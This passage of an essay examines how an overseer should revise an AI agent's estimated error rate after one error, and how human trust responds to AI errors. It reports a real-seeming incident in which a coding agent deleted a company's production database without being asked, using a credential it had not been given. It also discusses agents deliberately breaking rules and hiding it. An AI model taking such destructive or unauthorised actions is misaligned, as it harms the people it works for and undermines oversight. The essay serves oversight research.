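where p is the accident rate in a condition and w is that condition's share of future miles. The assessor is uncertain about both. Miles and accidents in a condition update only that condition's rate, through a beta distribution, while the number of miles driven in each condition updates the shares.

Suppose 950 of the agent's 1,000 tasks were routine and 50 were unusual, and the overseer starts with a uniform prior on the error rate for each kind. If the agent had got everything right, its estimated error rate would be 0.105% on routine tasks (1/952) and 1.9% on unusual ones (1/52). One error on an unusual task would double the estimate for unusual tasks and leave the estimate for routine tasks unchanged. The table shows the overall estimate for three possible mixes of future work.

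| Unusual tasks in future work | No error | Error on an unusual task | Error on a routine task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.21% |
| 5%, as before | 0.20% | 0.29% | 0.30% |
| 50% | 1.0% | 2.0% | 1.1% |

The kind of task the agent failed matters a great deal to the total if the mix of tasks changes, but hardly at all if the mix stays the same. Knowing the kind of task also helps the overseer decide where to look.

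The 950 clean routine tasks did not lower the estimate for unusual ones. That estimate still depends heavily on the prior because 50 tasks provide too little data.

In Popov's model, the forecast can get worse after a vehicle drives without accidents. In his invented example, the assessor expects a vehicle to drive 10% of its miles in the most dangerous of five conditions, where the estimated accident rate is 0.66% per mile. Five identical vehicles then drive 500 miles without an accident, 127 of them in that condition. The estimated rate there falls to 0.47%, but the condition's expected share of future miles rises to 23%, so the overall mean accident rate rises from 0.229% to 0.245%. The assessor's confidence that the true rate is below 0.2% falls from 41% to 36%, whereas a model that assumes the same rate in all conditions raises it to 56%. The worst-case method from earlier also assumes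 a single rate and gives 54%, so it isn't conservative here.

The forecast gets worse only because the assessor treats the test miles as a sample of future driving. With the original shares, the mean would have fallen to 0.195%. If the company chose difficult roads on purpose, the assessor should update the accident rates but not the shares. The same goes for an overseer who tests an agent with harder tasks after an error.

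The model also assumes that results in one condition provide no evidence about the others. Popov acknowledges that this is a strong assumption, since one fault can cause accidents in several conditions. The single-rate model takes the opposite extreme, treating every mile as if the vehicle had driven it in all conditions at once. The overseer needs to know what caused an error on an unusual task before deciding how much it should count against routine work.

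### Four kinds of cause

Suppose an agent deletes a customer's records. There are at least four possible explanations:

- a chance slip, in a task the agent normally gets right;
- a missing ability, so that it usually fails tasks of this kind;
- a bad instruction or permission, which led it to the wrong action or let it do something it should have been unable to do;
- a deliberate breach, in which it recognised a rule and broke it anyway.

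All four explanations account for the missing records equally well, so the overseer cannot distinguish them by the damage alone. The overseer has to look for findings that are more likely under one explanation than another. The probabilities below are made up for illustration, and the third column covers only bad instructions.

| Finding | Slip | Missing ability | Bad instruction | Deliberate breach |
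| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fails again on an identical rerun | 1% | 90% | 90% | 50% |
| Fails again with a corrected instruction | 1% | 90% | 1% | 50% |
| Tried to hide the deletion | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 20% |

An agent that lacks the ability is 90 times as likely to fail an identical rerun as one that merely slipped. But a failed rerun doesn't distinguish a missing ability from a bad instruction. To tell those apart, the overseer has to correct the instruction and try again. An attempt to hide the deletion is 200 times as likely under a deliberate breach as under any other explanation. If the overseer had put the probability of a breach at 1 in 1,000, finding such an attempt would raise it to 17%.

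The same deleted records can therefore justify very different conclusions, depending on why the agent deleted them. If it was a slip, it counts as one error in the agent's track record, with the modest effect worked out earlier. If the agent lacks an ability, it will probably fail most tasks of that kind, though it may be as good as ever at the rest. If the instruction was bad, other agents would probably have failed too, and the overseer has learned more about the instruction than about the agent.

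A deliberate breach is the worst case because the agent's clean record is then almost no evidence against another. An agent that breaks rules only when it has something to gain could also have done 999 tasks correctly, much as the eBay sellers built up good ratings before offering a fake painting.

Incidents often have more than one cause. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) sorts AI failures into four levels: technical components, the agent's operating loop (such as a skipped check), its conduct (such as an unauthorised action), and the surrounding network and governance. It notes that a severe incident can involve all four.

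### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026 an AI coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. Crane, who founded PocketOS, gives a first-hand account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Abdelwahab, who works for Railway, the company that hosted the database, gives another in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Both have an interest in where the blame falls, but they agree on most of the facts.

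The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was working on a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume, which nobody had asked it to do. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to send one command that deleted the live data.

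*AI coding assistant wipes company's entire database and then writes an apology* (Farrant, 2026) reports that PocketOS was down for more than 30 hours. Crane wrote his post before Railway recovered the data, when the newest backup he could use was three months old.

The agent chose to delete a volume instead of asking, used a credential it had not been given for the task, and assumed that the deletion would affect only the staging environment. *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026) reports that the volume had the same name in both environments, so the assumption was careless but not absurd.

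The agent did not choose the access it had. Crane had created the token to manage web domains, but it gave full control of the company's Railway account. He says Railway did not warn him of this and that its tokens could not be restricted. Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed, but admits that the setup process did not make the choice obvious. Railway's dashboard gave users 48 hours to undo a deletion, but the interface the agent used deleted the volume at once. Railway has since added the same delay to that interface.

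The access explains why the mistake did so much harm, but not why the agent tried to delete anything. Suppose an agent attempts an unauthorised deletion once in 10,000 tasks. With a narrower token, every attempt would fail harmlessly, but the agent would still try just as often. An overseer who counted only the damage would think the problem had gone away. To measure the agent's behaviour, they also need to log the requests the system refused.

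When Crane asked the agent why it had done this, it replied that it had guessed, and listed the rules it had broken. Crane calls this a confession, but it is weak evidence of the cause, because a language model would probably write a similar apology after a slip, a misunderstanding or a deliberate breach. The rule it quoted was also about destructive commands in git, a tool for tracking changes to code, and this was not a git command, though Crane says the project also had its own safety rules.

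Neither account mentions an attempt to hide the deletion. By the table above, this favours the innocent explanations over a deliberate breach by a ratio of only 1.25. A bad guess combined with excessive access seems the most likely explanation. The guess still counts against the agent, because a careful agent would have stopped to ask.

Nobody can calculate an error rate from this case, because neither account includes the number of tasks the agent had completed before the error. For the same reason, Pan and colleagues use such incident reports only to classify causes.

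### Rerunning the failed task

An overseer can often restore an AI agent's task to its starting point and run it again, and a few reruns are usually enough to tell a slip from a missing ability. If the agent succeeds in all of 20 reruns, the overseer can be 95% confident that it fails this task less than about 14% of the time. If it fails all 20, the overseer can be equally confident that it fails more than 86% of the time.

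The 20 reruns do not count as 20 tasks in the agent's track record, because they all repeat one task, which the overseer picked because the agent had failed it. The overseer should also leave the original failure out when estimating how often the agent fails this task, because that failure is why the task was picked.

Whether an agent's errors are random or systematic matters even when the overall error rate is the same. One agent might have a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing any task, while another always fails one kind of task that makes up 1 in 1,000 of its work. The second agent's overseer can prevent all of its errors by giving those tasks to someone else, but the first agent's overseer can't do this because any task might fail.

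*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* measured how often agents get different results on the same task. It tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, and ran each task five times. If s is the share of runs that succeed, a task's consistency score is (2s − 1)². The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, 0.64 if it succeeds nine times in ten, and 0 if it succeeds half the time.

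Consistency was low for all the models, even with the adjustable randomness in their output turned off wherever possible. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Overall reliability, which also covers robustness and how well agents predict their own failures, improved only slightly over the 24 months, although accuracy rose substantially. Most models handled technical faults such as a failing tool well, but many were sensitive to the wording of an instruction. An overseer investigating an error should therefore reword the instruction in some reruns.

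These results do not apply directly to an agent that gets 999 tasks in 1,000 right. If that agent were equally likely to fail on each task, its consistency score would be 0.996. The low scores come from harder tasks, which the models could do but not reliably.

In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) used reruns to test whether one AI model can find and correct another's mistake. They built a simulated back office for an online retailer, where agents issue refunds, cancel orders, send emails and adjust stock. Of the agents' 792 first attempts, 124 ended in clear failure. They ran each of those failed tasks twice more, and 78 were systematic, meaning the agent failed at least two of its three attempts. They then restarted each of these 78 runs five times from just before the first irreversible action, and kept the 62 in which the agent succeeded at most once. About half of the original failures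 were therefore highly repeatable, and more than a third did not recur in either of the extra attempts.

A stronger agent, which completed 92% of its tasks on the first attempt, had only three systematic failures in 210 attempts. In replays of those three, it succeeded 60% to 80% of the time. This suggests that a more reliable agent's errors are more often slips, but three failures are too few to establish it.

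To diagnose a failure, a second model reads the record of the whole run, picks one step and proposes a different action for it. The program restores the exact state before that step, carries out an action and lets the original agent continue alone. It does this five times with the new action and five times with the original, and the score is the difference between the two success rates.

The comparison is essential because agents often succeed on a second try. When Canale and Soulis restarted the failed runs from a random step without correcting anything, 28% succeeded. An overseer who changes an agent's instructions, reruns the task once and sees it succeed may be crediting the change for a success that was due to luck.

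The best of the 13 models tested, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51 percentage points, and the worst raised it by 32. None of the differences between models was statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. Five of the 62 failures could not be repaired by any model. When one model diagnosed every failure twice, it chose the same step both times in only 74% of cases.

In a second test, models watched runs as they unfolded and could replace one action before it took effect. GPT-6.1 Sol improved the success rate by 45 points when it diagnosed failures afterwards, but by only 31 points when it intervened live in the same runs. The other three models that took both tests showed no clear difference. A model that explains errors well may therefore not be as good at preventing them.

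Fixing an error does not establish what caused it. Canale and Soulis describe an agent that skips the refund policy at step 5 and issues the wrong refund at step 40. Correcting either step can save the task. But an overseer who wants to know which other tasks are at risk needs to find out why the agent skipped the policy.

The results come from one simulated business and small models, and a single agent produced 41 of the 62 failures. The method also requires the overseer to restore the exact earlier state. This is easy in a simulation, but once an agent has emailed a real customer, the overseer can only rerun the task in a faithful copy of the system.

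### Copies and new versions

Copies of an AI model share the same faults, so if one copy fails a task because it lacks an ability, the others will probably fail that task too. One employee's mistake, by contrast, is weak evidence about their colleagues.

One copy's successes are also evidence about the other copies. Suppose ten identical copies have each done 1,000 similar tasks and made one error in total. With a uniform prior, the failing copy's own record gives an estimated error rate of 0.2%, while the combined record gives 0.02% (2/10,002). Combining the records makes the error look less alarming, but any fault behind it affects ten times as much work as it would in a single copy.

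Using one copy of an agent to check another is less safe than it looks. If an agent fails 1 task in 1,000 and a reviewer independently misses 1 error in 100, 1 error would get through in every 100,000 tasks. If the reviewer is a copy with the same blind spot, the rate could be close to 1 in 1,000. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended strongly to fail together.

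Copies of an agent can still face different conditions. In *Dynamic safety assessment of Autonomous Vehicle based on Multivariate Bayesian Inference (DyAVSA)*, Popov (2025) proposes estimating each vehicle's risk from two sources: the whole fleet's record, for the accident rate in each condition, and the vehicle's own record, for how often it meets that condition. He notes that Waymo recalled its entire robotaxi fleet after one accident in Phoenix. With his method, a company could recall only the vehicles whose driving conditions make them too dangerous. This makes sense if the risk is confined to those conditions, but a fault that could appear anywhere justifies recalling the whole fleet. Popov tested the idea only on invented data because he could not find sufficiently detailed accident records.

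AI agents can also differ in their instructions, memory, tools and permissions. A copy of the PocketOS agent whose token had fewer permissions might make the same bad guess without doing the same damage.

An update weakens the old record because it may change the error rate. Pan and colleagues say that evidence about an AI system can expire when someone changes its model, prompt, tools or policies, and that the affected parts need new tests. An assessor can keep some of the old evidence, as in the earlier calculations on credit for repairs.

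Suppose the overseer estimated the agent's error rate at 0.1% before an update. They are 90% sure the update left the rate unchanged, and expect a rate of 1% if it did not. The update alone raises the estimate to 0.19%, about as much as the error on the 1,000th task did under a uniform prior. If the agent fails its first task after the update, the probability that the update made it worse rises from 10% to 53%, and the estimated error rate rises to about 0.57%.

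A successful rerun may also reveal little about the version that failed if the provider has changed the model since the error, because the success may reflect the new version. Canale and Soulis point out that models served over the internet can change over time, whereas users can keep a fixed copy of an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download.

### Errors that reviewers miss

If reviewers catch only half of an agent's errors, one recorded error in 1,000 tasks suggests the agent made about two. The 95% upper bound on the error rate also doubles, so after 1,000 tasks with no recorded errors it is 0.6% instead of 0.3%.

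A recorded error is just as informative when reviewers miss some errors. If they catch half of all errors, the probability that they record one on a given task is 2.5% for a degraded agent and 0.05% for one at the standard, so the likelihood ratio is still 50. Apparent successes become weaker evidence, because some of them are really errors. Offsetting one recorded error takes 78 successes if reviewers catch every error, 158 if they catch half, and almost 400 if they catch a fifth.

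Real detection rates can be very low. If reviewers caught an agent's errors only as often as Anthropic's paid testers refused the dangerous command (13.6%), one recorded error would suggest about seven in total. Reviewers may also be less careful with AI work. Aquino describes a study by Boston Consulting Group and a Boston University professor in which managers were less likely to review a document carefully if they believed an "AI employee" had produced it.

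Some errors are much easier to miss than others. Crane started getting messages about failing systems almost immediately, but a slightly wrong refund might go unnoticed for months. Pan and colleagues also count a correct answer as a failure if the agent reached it by unsound reasoning, and a request for human review as a success if the agent recognises that it lacks support for an answer. This definition of error covers more than bad outcomes and is harder to apply, but it can expose a weakness before it does any harm.

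Reviewers can also record errors that never happened. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in a customer-service benchmark, because earlier researchers had found mistakes in the other 24, such as wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions. If a reviewer wrongly marked 1 in 1,000 correct results as errors, about half the recorded errors for an agent at the standard would be false, and the likelihood ratio for a recorded error would fall from 50 to about 25. When an agent has only one recorded error in 1,000 tasks, it is worth checking that the error is real.

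An overseer can also catch more errors after the first one because they start to look more closely. If reviewers go from catching half of the errors to catching all of them, the recorded error rate doubles even though the agent has not changed. The increase will look like deterioration on a CUSUM chart that isn't adjusted for the change in detection.

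## How people's trust changes after an error

An overseer who followed the calculations above would revise their estimate of an agent by a specific amount after each error. Psychologists have studied how people actually respond. Some experiments measure trust, which is what people say or believe about an agent. Others measure reliance, which is how far people act on its work, for instance by taking its advice or letting it run unwatched. The two often change together after an error, but in several experiments only one changed.

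Much of the research goes back to four studies. In one of them, from 1992, Lee and Moray had people run a simulated pasteurisation plant with two pumps and a heater, each of which they could control by hand or leave on automatic. According to *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021), a pump malfunctioned on only two trials, the 26th and the 40th. People's trust rose slightly while the pumps worked and dropped sharply after each fault.

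In 1993 the psychologist Paul Slovic asked people how news about a nuclear power plant would change their trust. Bad news lowered trust more than good news raised it, a pattern known as trust asymmetry. Participants were reacting to imagined news, so the result concerns trust and not reliance.

In 2000 Yaniv and Kleinberger gave people advice about the dates of historical events. People learned to tell good advisers from bad ones even without being told the right answers. In 2015 Dietvorst and colleagues reported what they called algorithm aversion, in which people who had seen a forecasting algorithm make mistakes became reluctant to use it and judged it more harshly than a human who made mistakes.

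Later experiments have repeatedly confirmed the asymmetry. They have also cast doubt on whether people can judge an adviser without feedback and whether people generally prefer human advisers to machines.

### Trust after each success and failure

Lee and Moray's participants saw only two faults, so the sharp drops might have come from surprise at a rare event. Yang and colleagues tested whether the asymmetry persists when errors are common. They showed 75 people a series of pictures and then gave them 40 trials. In each trial, participants chose which of two pictures they had seen before, and an automated aid then recommended one of the two. They made a final choice, learned whether it was right, and rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100. The aid was right in 70%, 80% or 90% of trials, depending on the group.

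| Aid's advice | Person's first answer | Person's final answer | Average change in trust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | +1.9 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | −5.0 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |

Among trials in which the person gave the same answers, a failure lowered trust about three times as much as a success raised it. At these averages, an aid would still gain trust over time if it were right more than about three times in four. After the last trial, average trust was 57 in the aid that was right 70% of the time, 74 at 80% and 82 at 90%. The change in trust after each success or failure did not differ significantly between the groups, so the less reliable aids ended up with less trust mainly because they failed more often.

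Trust in the aid fell 5.0 points when its bad advice led the person to abandon a correct answer, but only 3.7 when the person ignored the advice. Yang and colleagues call this outcome bias, since the aid made the same mistake in both cases. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the outcome, because people chose when to follow the advice and may have followed it when they already trusted the aid more. But if the bias is real, overseers will tend to underrate errors that a reviewer catches in time.

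In *Clustering Human Trust Dynamics for Customized Real-time Prediction*, Liu, Akash and colleagues (2021) tracked how people's trust fell and recovered. Participants watched recordings of a simulated automated car approaching ten intersections and rated their trust after each one. At some intersections the car braked late and hard, starting less than 25 metres from the stop line instead of more than 60. The analysis covers 138 people who saw at least one of these bad stops and some good ones afterwards.

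Trust built up gradually while the car stopped smoothly, fell sharply after a bad stop, and then recovered more slowly than it had first grown. In one version of the drive, average trust started at about 77 and rose until the fifth intersection. The first bad stop, at the sixth intersection, lowered trust much more than another at the tenth.

Liu and colleagues also classified 102 participants as "confident" and 36 as "skeptical". The skeptical participants started with less trust, lost it faster after a bad stop and had less during the recovery. This comparison is partly circular, because the sorting used those same features of people's ratings. But separate models for the two groups predicted trust about 30% more accurately than a single model for everyone, while splitting people by age or gender helped little. So two overseers who see the same error may react quite differently, and knowing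 their age or gender is little help in predicting which of them will overreact.

These participants all saw far fewer than 999 correct tasks before the first error. In Lee and Moray's experiment, the first fault came on trial 26, and Liu and colleagues' participants saw at most five good stops beforehand. We can't tell from these experiments whether a much longer clean record would make the first error more shocking or make people more forgiving.

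### When the error comes

When an error occurs seems to affect how much trust people lose, but researchers disagree about whether early or late errors damage trust more. In the simplest model of reliability, by contrast, an error counts the same wherever it falls in the record.

*How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification* (Freel, Pias and colleagues, 2025) tested how a single error affects trust. In the study, 364 people worked with an image classifier, either as military operators looking for security risks or as moderators protecting children on social media. Each person saw 14 images. In most groups, the classifier wrongly flagged one harmless image. This error was either severe or minor, and it came first, last or at a random point. A control group saw no errors.

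They conclude that trust depended on the timing and severity of the error as well as accuracy, and that the order of results could sway people, especially in the lower-stakes setting. They warn that a designer could exploit this by arranging for a session to end on a success.

Earlier experiments with robots gave mixed results on when an error damages trust most. In one that Freel and colleagues cite, a robot that failed at the end of a task lost more trust than one that failed early or midway. Rossi and colleagues found that severe errors did more damage at the beginning.

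People in Freel and colleagues' experiment rated their trust only once, after the last image. An error on the first image was followed by 13 successes, and an error on the last by none, so a larger effect of late errors could mean either that people overweight recent events or that trust had no time to recover. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to keep asking about trust for some time after the error. A late error is also better evidence of a recent breakdown, as the CUSUM calculations showed, so giving it extra weight isn't necessarily a mistake.

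### What kind of error it is

In *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026) used bets to measure people's confidence in a robot. They showed 326 people videos of a robot arm that was supposed to put a plastic bottle in the trash. Before each video, people bet $2 on either the robot or a coin flip, and said how confident they were. Combining the bet and the confidence gives a score from −5 (very confident in the coin) to +5 (very confident in the robot). The table shows how the score changed after people saw a failure.

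| What the robot did | Average change in score |
| --- | --- |
| Pushed the bottle without gripping it | −3.4 |
| Froze for 15 seconds | −2.5 |
| Put a marker in a mug | −1.7 |
| Put a stapler in the trash | −0.7 |
| Put a reusable thermos in the trash | +0.2 |

People judged the robot most harshly when it physically couldn't do the task, and least harshly when it smoothly did the wrong thing. The evidence that the type of failure mattered is weak, because the difference falls just short of significance after correction for multiple tests. The thermos result also partly reflects a misunderstanding, since 42% of those who saw that video thought the robot had succeeded.

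If the pattern is real, it should worry anyone overseeing an AI agent, because the PocketOS agent that deleted a live database also competently carried out the wrong action. In fairness, the participants were betting on whether the robot would put the bottle in the bin next time, not on whether the robot was safe to leave near their belongings. Putting a stapler in the trash is evidence for the first, since it shows that the robot can pick things up and drop them in a bin.

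Confidence recovered quickly. After two more videos in which the robot succeeded, 95% of all participants bet on it with at least moderate confidence. Those who had first seen a failure without a success were still slightly less confident, with an average score of 3.9 against 4.6 for everyone else. But they had also seen only two successes instead of three, so the failure may not explain the whole gap. When the robot failed and then succeeded within the same video, its score was statistically indistinguishable from when it succeeded straight away.

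Trust recovered more slowly in the driving study. The experiments differ in too many ways to say why, but one difference is that the bets were about a single simple task that people had just watched the robot complete, while Liu and colleagues asked people about their general attitude to a car.

People might lose more trust in an AI system when it fails at something they would find easy. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, with 577 people and an AI tool that draws diagrams. Each person watched the tool attempt ten diagrams and fail on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complicated. They then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, knowing they would earn 50 cents if it produced the right diagram.

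The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. It was 23 cents when the errors were on easy diagrams and 25 when they were on hard ones, but the difference was not significant. An earlier study by Papenmeier and colleagues found that people thought a model less accurate if it failed on tasks labelled easy. The two results may be compatible, because the earlier study measured beliefs and the bids measured reliance. In Anthis and colleagues' questionnaire, people's expectations of AI also fell slightly more after errors on easy diagrams.

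The bids also fell surprisingly little as errors increased. Someone who expected the tool to succeed 90% of the time, and who cared only about average winnings, would bid up to 45 cents. At a 50% success rate, they would bid up to 25 cents. Actual bids started much lower, perhaps because people had to write their own instructions to the tool and doubted that they could. But if that doubt lowered every bid by the same proportion, the bid after five errors should have been 15 cents, not 21. Participants seem to have underreacted to the extra errors, unless they gave a lot of weight to what they already believed about AI.

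### When reliance recovers and trust does not

Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, had 131 people classify images. Some sorted geometric shapes by rules they had to work out, and others judged whether pictures were real or AI-generated. They worked alone in the first session, and in the second they got advice that supposedly came from an AI. The advice was right about 90% of the time for the first 72 images, dropped to 75%, 60% and finally 45% over the next 72, and returned to 90% for the last 72.

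Peters and Scharlau scored performance with d′, a measure of how well someone tells two categories apart, where 0 is guessing. People averaged 0.95 on their own. They scored about 2.0 with good advice, about 1.3 or 1.4 while the advice was bad, and 2.0 again when it improved. This recovery suggests that the bad advice hadn't put people off using the AI, since their final scores would then probably have stayed closer to 0.95. People also said at the end that they were using the advice about as much as they had at first.

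Their stated trust did not recover in the same way. It showed no clear change after the drop to 75% accuracy, fell by the end of the bad phase, and stayed down in the two later ratings. According to the paper's abstract, trust rose after the errors, but according to its results and discussion, trust fell. A fall makes more sense, but the inconsistency makes the trust result less secure than the performance scores.

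These people's behaviour suggests that the bad phase did no lasting damage, but an overseer who asked them how they felt about the AI would have concluded that it had. A questionnaire after an incident is therefore a poor guide to whether people are checking the agent more closely.

Peters and Scharlau also told half of their participants beforehand to stay sceptical and decide for themselves when to use the advice. The instruction did not improve their performance. They benefited slightly less from correct advice, and incorrect advice harmed them only slightly less, if at all. Telling reviewers to be careful may therefore be a weak response to an error if it doesn't help them recognise the next one.

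### Errors that people do not see

In all the experiments described so far, people either learned that the agent had failed or had a fair chance of noticing. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) examined what happens when people lack that information.

Their participants first answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, each with two possible answers. They then discussed five of the questions with an AI adviser and answered those again. On the first four, the adviser argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, which gave it a track record. On the fifth, it always argued against the participant's original answer. Some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation and others didn't. The table shows how many participants ended up agreeing with the adviser on the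 fifth question.

| Fifth question | Feedback | Adviser previously always right | Adviser previously always wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One the person was unsure about | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| One the person was unsure about | No | 90% | 89% |
| One the person was confident about and had right | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| One the person was confident about and had right | No | 38% | 48% |

The results for unsure participants come from two experiments, with 123 and 128 people. The results for confident participants come from one experiment with 420 people, which assigned feedback at random and also tested short written hints. In that experiment, the adviser was always wrong on the fifth question, so every percentage in the last two rows is the share of people it persuaded to give up a correct answer.

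People who got feedback relied much less on an adviser that had been wrong, but without feedback the adviser's record made no detectable difference. The 10-point gap in favour of the always-wrong adviser in the last row isn't statistically significant, so it doesn't show that people prefer bad advisers.

People without feedback rejected many of the adviser's errors without becoming more wary of it on the next question. In the experiment with confident participants, they accepted 81% of the adviser's true claims during the first four conversations but only 48% of its false ones. In the earlier experiment without feedback, they also rated the always-wrong adviser as wrong more often than the always-right one, yet followed it just as much. Peters and Scharlau's participants similarly kept relying on an AI after their trust had fallen, but that AI deserved much more reliance than this adviser.

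The findings seem to contradict Yaniv and Kleinberger, whose participants could recognise bad advisers without feedback. Jones and colleagues suggest that the form of the advice explains the difference. An adviser who dates the US constitution to 1450, or gives a range of several centuries, reveals their ignorance. A choice between two answers reveals less about what the adviser knows, and a fluent explanation can make a wrong answer sound plausible. Across the experiment with confident participants, the adviser won agreement 42% of the time when it could argue its case in conversation and 17% when it could only state an answer.

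These percentages may not apply directly to an ordinary AI agent. Jones and colleagues instructed the adviser to be as persuasive as possible, even when it was wrong, and four wrong answers out of four is a far worse record than one error in 1,000 tasks. Regardless of these differences, an error can't lower people's reliance on an agent if they never find out about it, and the previous section showed how easily reviewers miss errors.

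The results with feedback also suggest that people start out trusting AI and lose that trust when it proves wrong, instead of waiting for it to earn their trust. In the first experiment, the always-wrong adviser won 56% of its disagreements in the first conversation and 35% in the fourth. But after four visible errors in a row, it won 61% of disagreements on the fifth question, when people were less sure of their own answers.

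### Whether people judge machines more harshly

Since Dietvorst and colleagues reported algorithm aversion, other researchers have found the opposite. In 2019 Logg and colleagues described algorithm appreciation, in which people prefer an algorithm's judgement to a person's. Jones and colleagues found some of both in their last experiment.

In that experiment, 263 people received advice either from an AI model or from another participant, with feedback after each question. The adviser had been right on either all of the first four questions or only two of them. On the fifth, the AI persuaded 90% of people if its record was perfect and 55% if it was mixed. Human advisers persuaded 51% with a perfect record and 45% with a mixed one.

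The mixed record reduced the AI's persuasiveness by 35 percentage points and the human advisers' by only 6. Even so, the AI with two errors in four was about as persuasive as a human with none. Its larger drop looks like algorithm aversion, but its persuasiveness also had further to fall, since it had persuaded 83% of people in its first disagreement, compared with 50% for humans.

It's hard to say how much of this comes from people's attitudes to machines. Nobody told participants which kind of adviser they had. Nearly all of those with an AI guessed correctly, but about half of those with a human thought it was an AI. The AI also wrote messages about four times as long as the humans did, and the human advisers often had to argue for answers they didn't believe.

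People can lose trust in a human expert after one mistake. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) gave 157 people a simulated session with a human academic adviser. In half of the conditions, the adviser failed to notice that the student had picked an invalid course. Then either the adviser found the problem in a rule book or an AI assistant pointed it out, so every student ended up with a valid schedule.

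People still trusted the adviser less after the mistake and were less willing to use them again. The AI assistant gained no significant trust for catching the mistake. Only 109 participants had an AI assistant in their session, so the experiment could have missed a small gain. The assistant was also never wrong, so people had little to compare its performance with. Still, an organisation that publicises how well its safeguards caught an error shouldn't assume this will restore confidence in whoever made it.

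### What experienced Claude Code users do

Laboratory experiments last an hour or two at most, except for a few that bring people back for another session. Company data cover people who have used an agent for much longer. Experienced users of Claude Code approve more actions automatically, but they also interrupt more often. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to intervening when something needs attention.

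An interruption may not be a sign of lost trust. When Anthropic had Claude classify a sample of 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help to continue alone. Only some of these interruptions involve what an overseer would count as an error.

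Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. We would expect this if people were adjusting to a better agent, but the trends could also have separate causes, such as staff learning to write clearer instructions.

These data can't show how a user reacts to a single error because they are averages over many people with similar amounts of experience. If every user switched off automatic approval after a bad mistake and switched it back on a week later, the average could still rise smoothly. The group with hundreds of sessions also excludes anyone who gave up on the product after an early error, so its high rate of automatic approval may exaggerate how forgiving people are.

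Anthropic adds that experienced users may be attempting harder tasks, which would lead to more interruptions even if their trust hadn't changed. It also points out that software is unusually easy to test. Programmers often find out quickly whether the agent's code runs, so they are more like the participants in Jones and colleagues' study who received feedback than those who didn't. In fields where errors take months to surface, users might grant agents autonomy just as readily, with much less reason to do so.

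To measure how one error affects trust, a company would need to identify sessions in which the agent clearly failed and the user noticed. It could then compare each user's approvals and interruptions before and after the failure, and compare those with the behavior of similar users whose agent had not failed. Approval settings have become a poorer measure of trust now that automated review is the default on several plans, because a user who leaves the default on may never have decided to trust the agent.

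## Whether fast loss and slow recovery of trust is justified

Psychologists often call trust asymmetry a negativity bias, which implies that people who lose trust quickly and regain it slowly are making a mistake. The argument runs as follows:

1. An error lowers people's trust more than a success raises it.
2. Someone who judged the evidence correctly would give an error and a success equal weight.
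3. Therefore people overreact to errors.

The experiments support premise 1, but premise 2 is ambiguous. "Equal weight" could mean that each outcome counts once, or that each outcome moves the estimate equally far. Bayesian updating with a fixed error rate counts each outcome once, but if the overseer believes the agent is reliable, an error moves the estimate much further than a success does.

As noted earlier, an overseer should never expect their estimate to rise or fall on average. If the estimated success rate is t, the overseer expects t/(1 − t) successes for every failure, so a failure has to lower the estimate t/(1 − t) times as far as a success raises it. At 99.9%, the ratio is 999. If the overseer expects an agent to succeed only 10% of the time, a success should raise the estimate nine times as far as a failure lowers it.

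An error in the running example matters because a degraded agent is much more likely than a reliable one to make it. The difference is large enough that it takes 78 successes to offset one error. Rarity alone doesn't make an event informative. If power cuts ruin 1 task in 1,000 no matter who is doing the work, losing a task to a power cut is no evidence about the agent.

In the memory experiment by Yang and colleagues, a failure lowered trust about three times as much as a success raised it. For someone who knew how reliable the aid was, the drop should have been 2.3 times the rise if the aid was right 70% of the time, 4 times at 80% and 9 times at 90%. The changes in trust did not differ significantly between the three reliability levels, so participants seem to have reacted slightly too strongly to errors by the least reliable aid and too weakly to errors by the most reliable one. This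 comparison is rough because a trust rating is not an estimate of how often the aid is right, but a threefold difference is not in itself evidence of overreaction.

### Whether people count failures more than once

To find out whether people overreact, we need to separate how far trust moves from how heavily people count each outcome. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, make this possible by modeling a person's trust with the same beta distribution that the overseer used for error rates, where α now counts good experiences and β bad ones. The predicted trust is the mean, α/(α + β). Each success adds a weight w_s to α, and each failure adds a weight w_f to β. The ratio w_f/w_s measures how heavily a person counts a failure relative to a success, and it equals 1 for someone who weighs them evenly.

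In this model, a failure moves trust further than a success when

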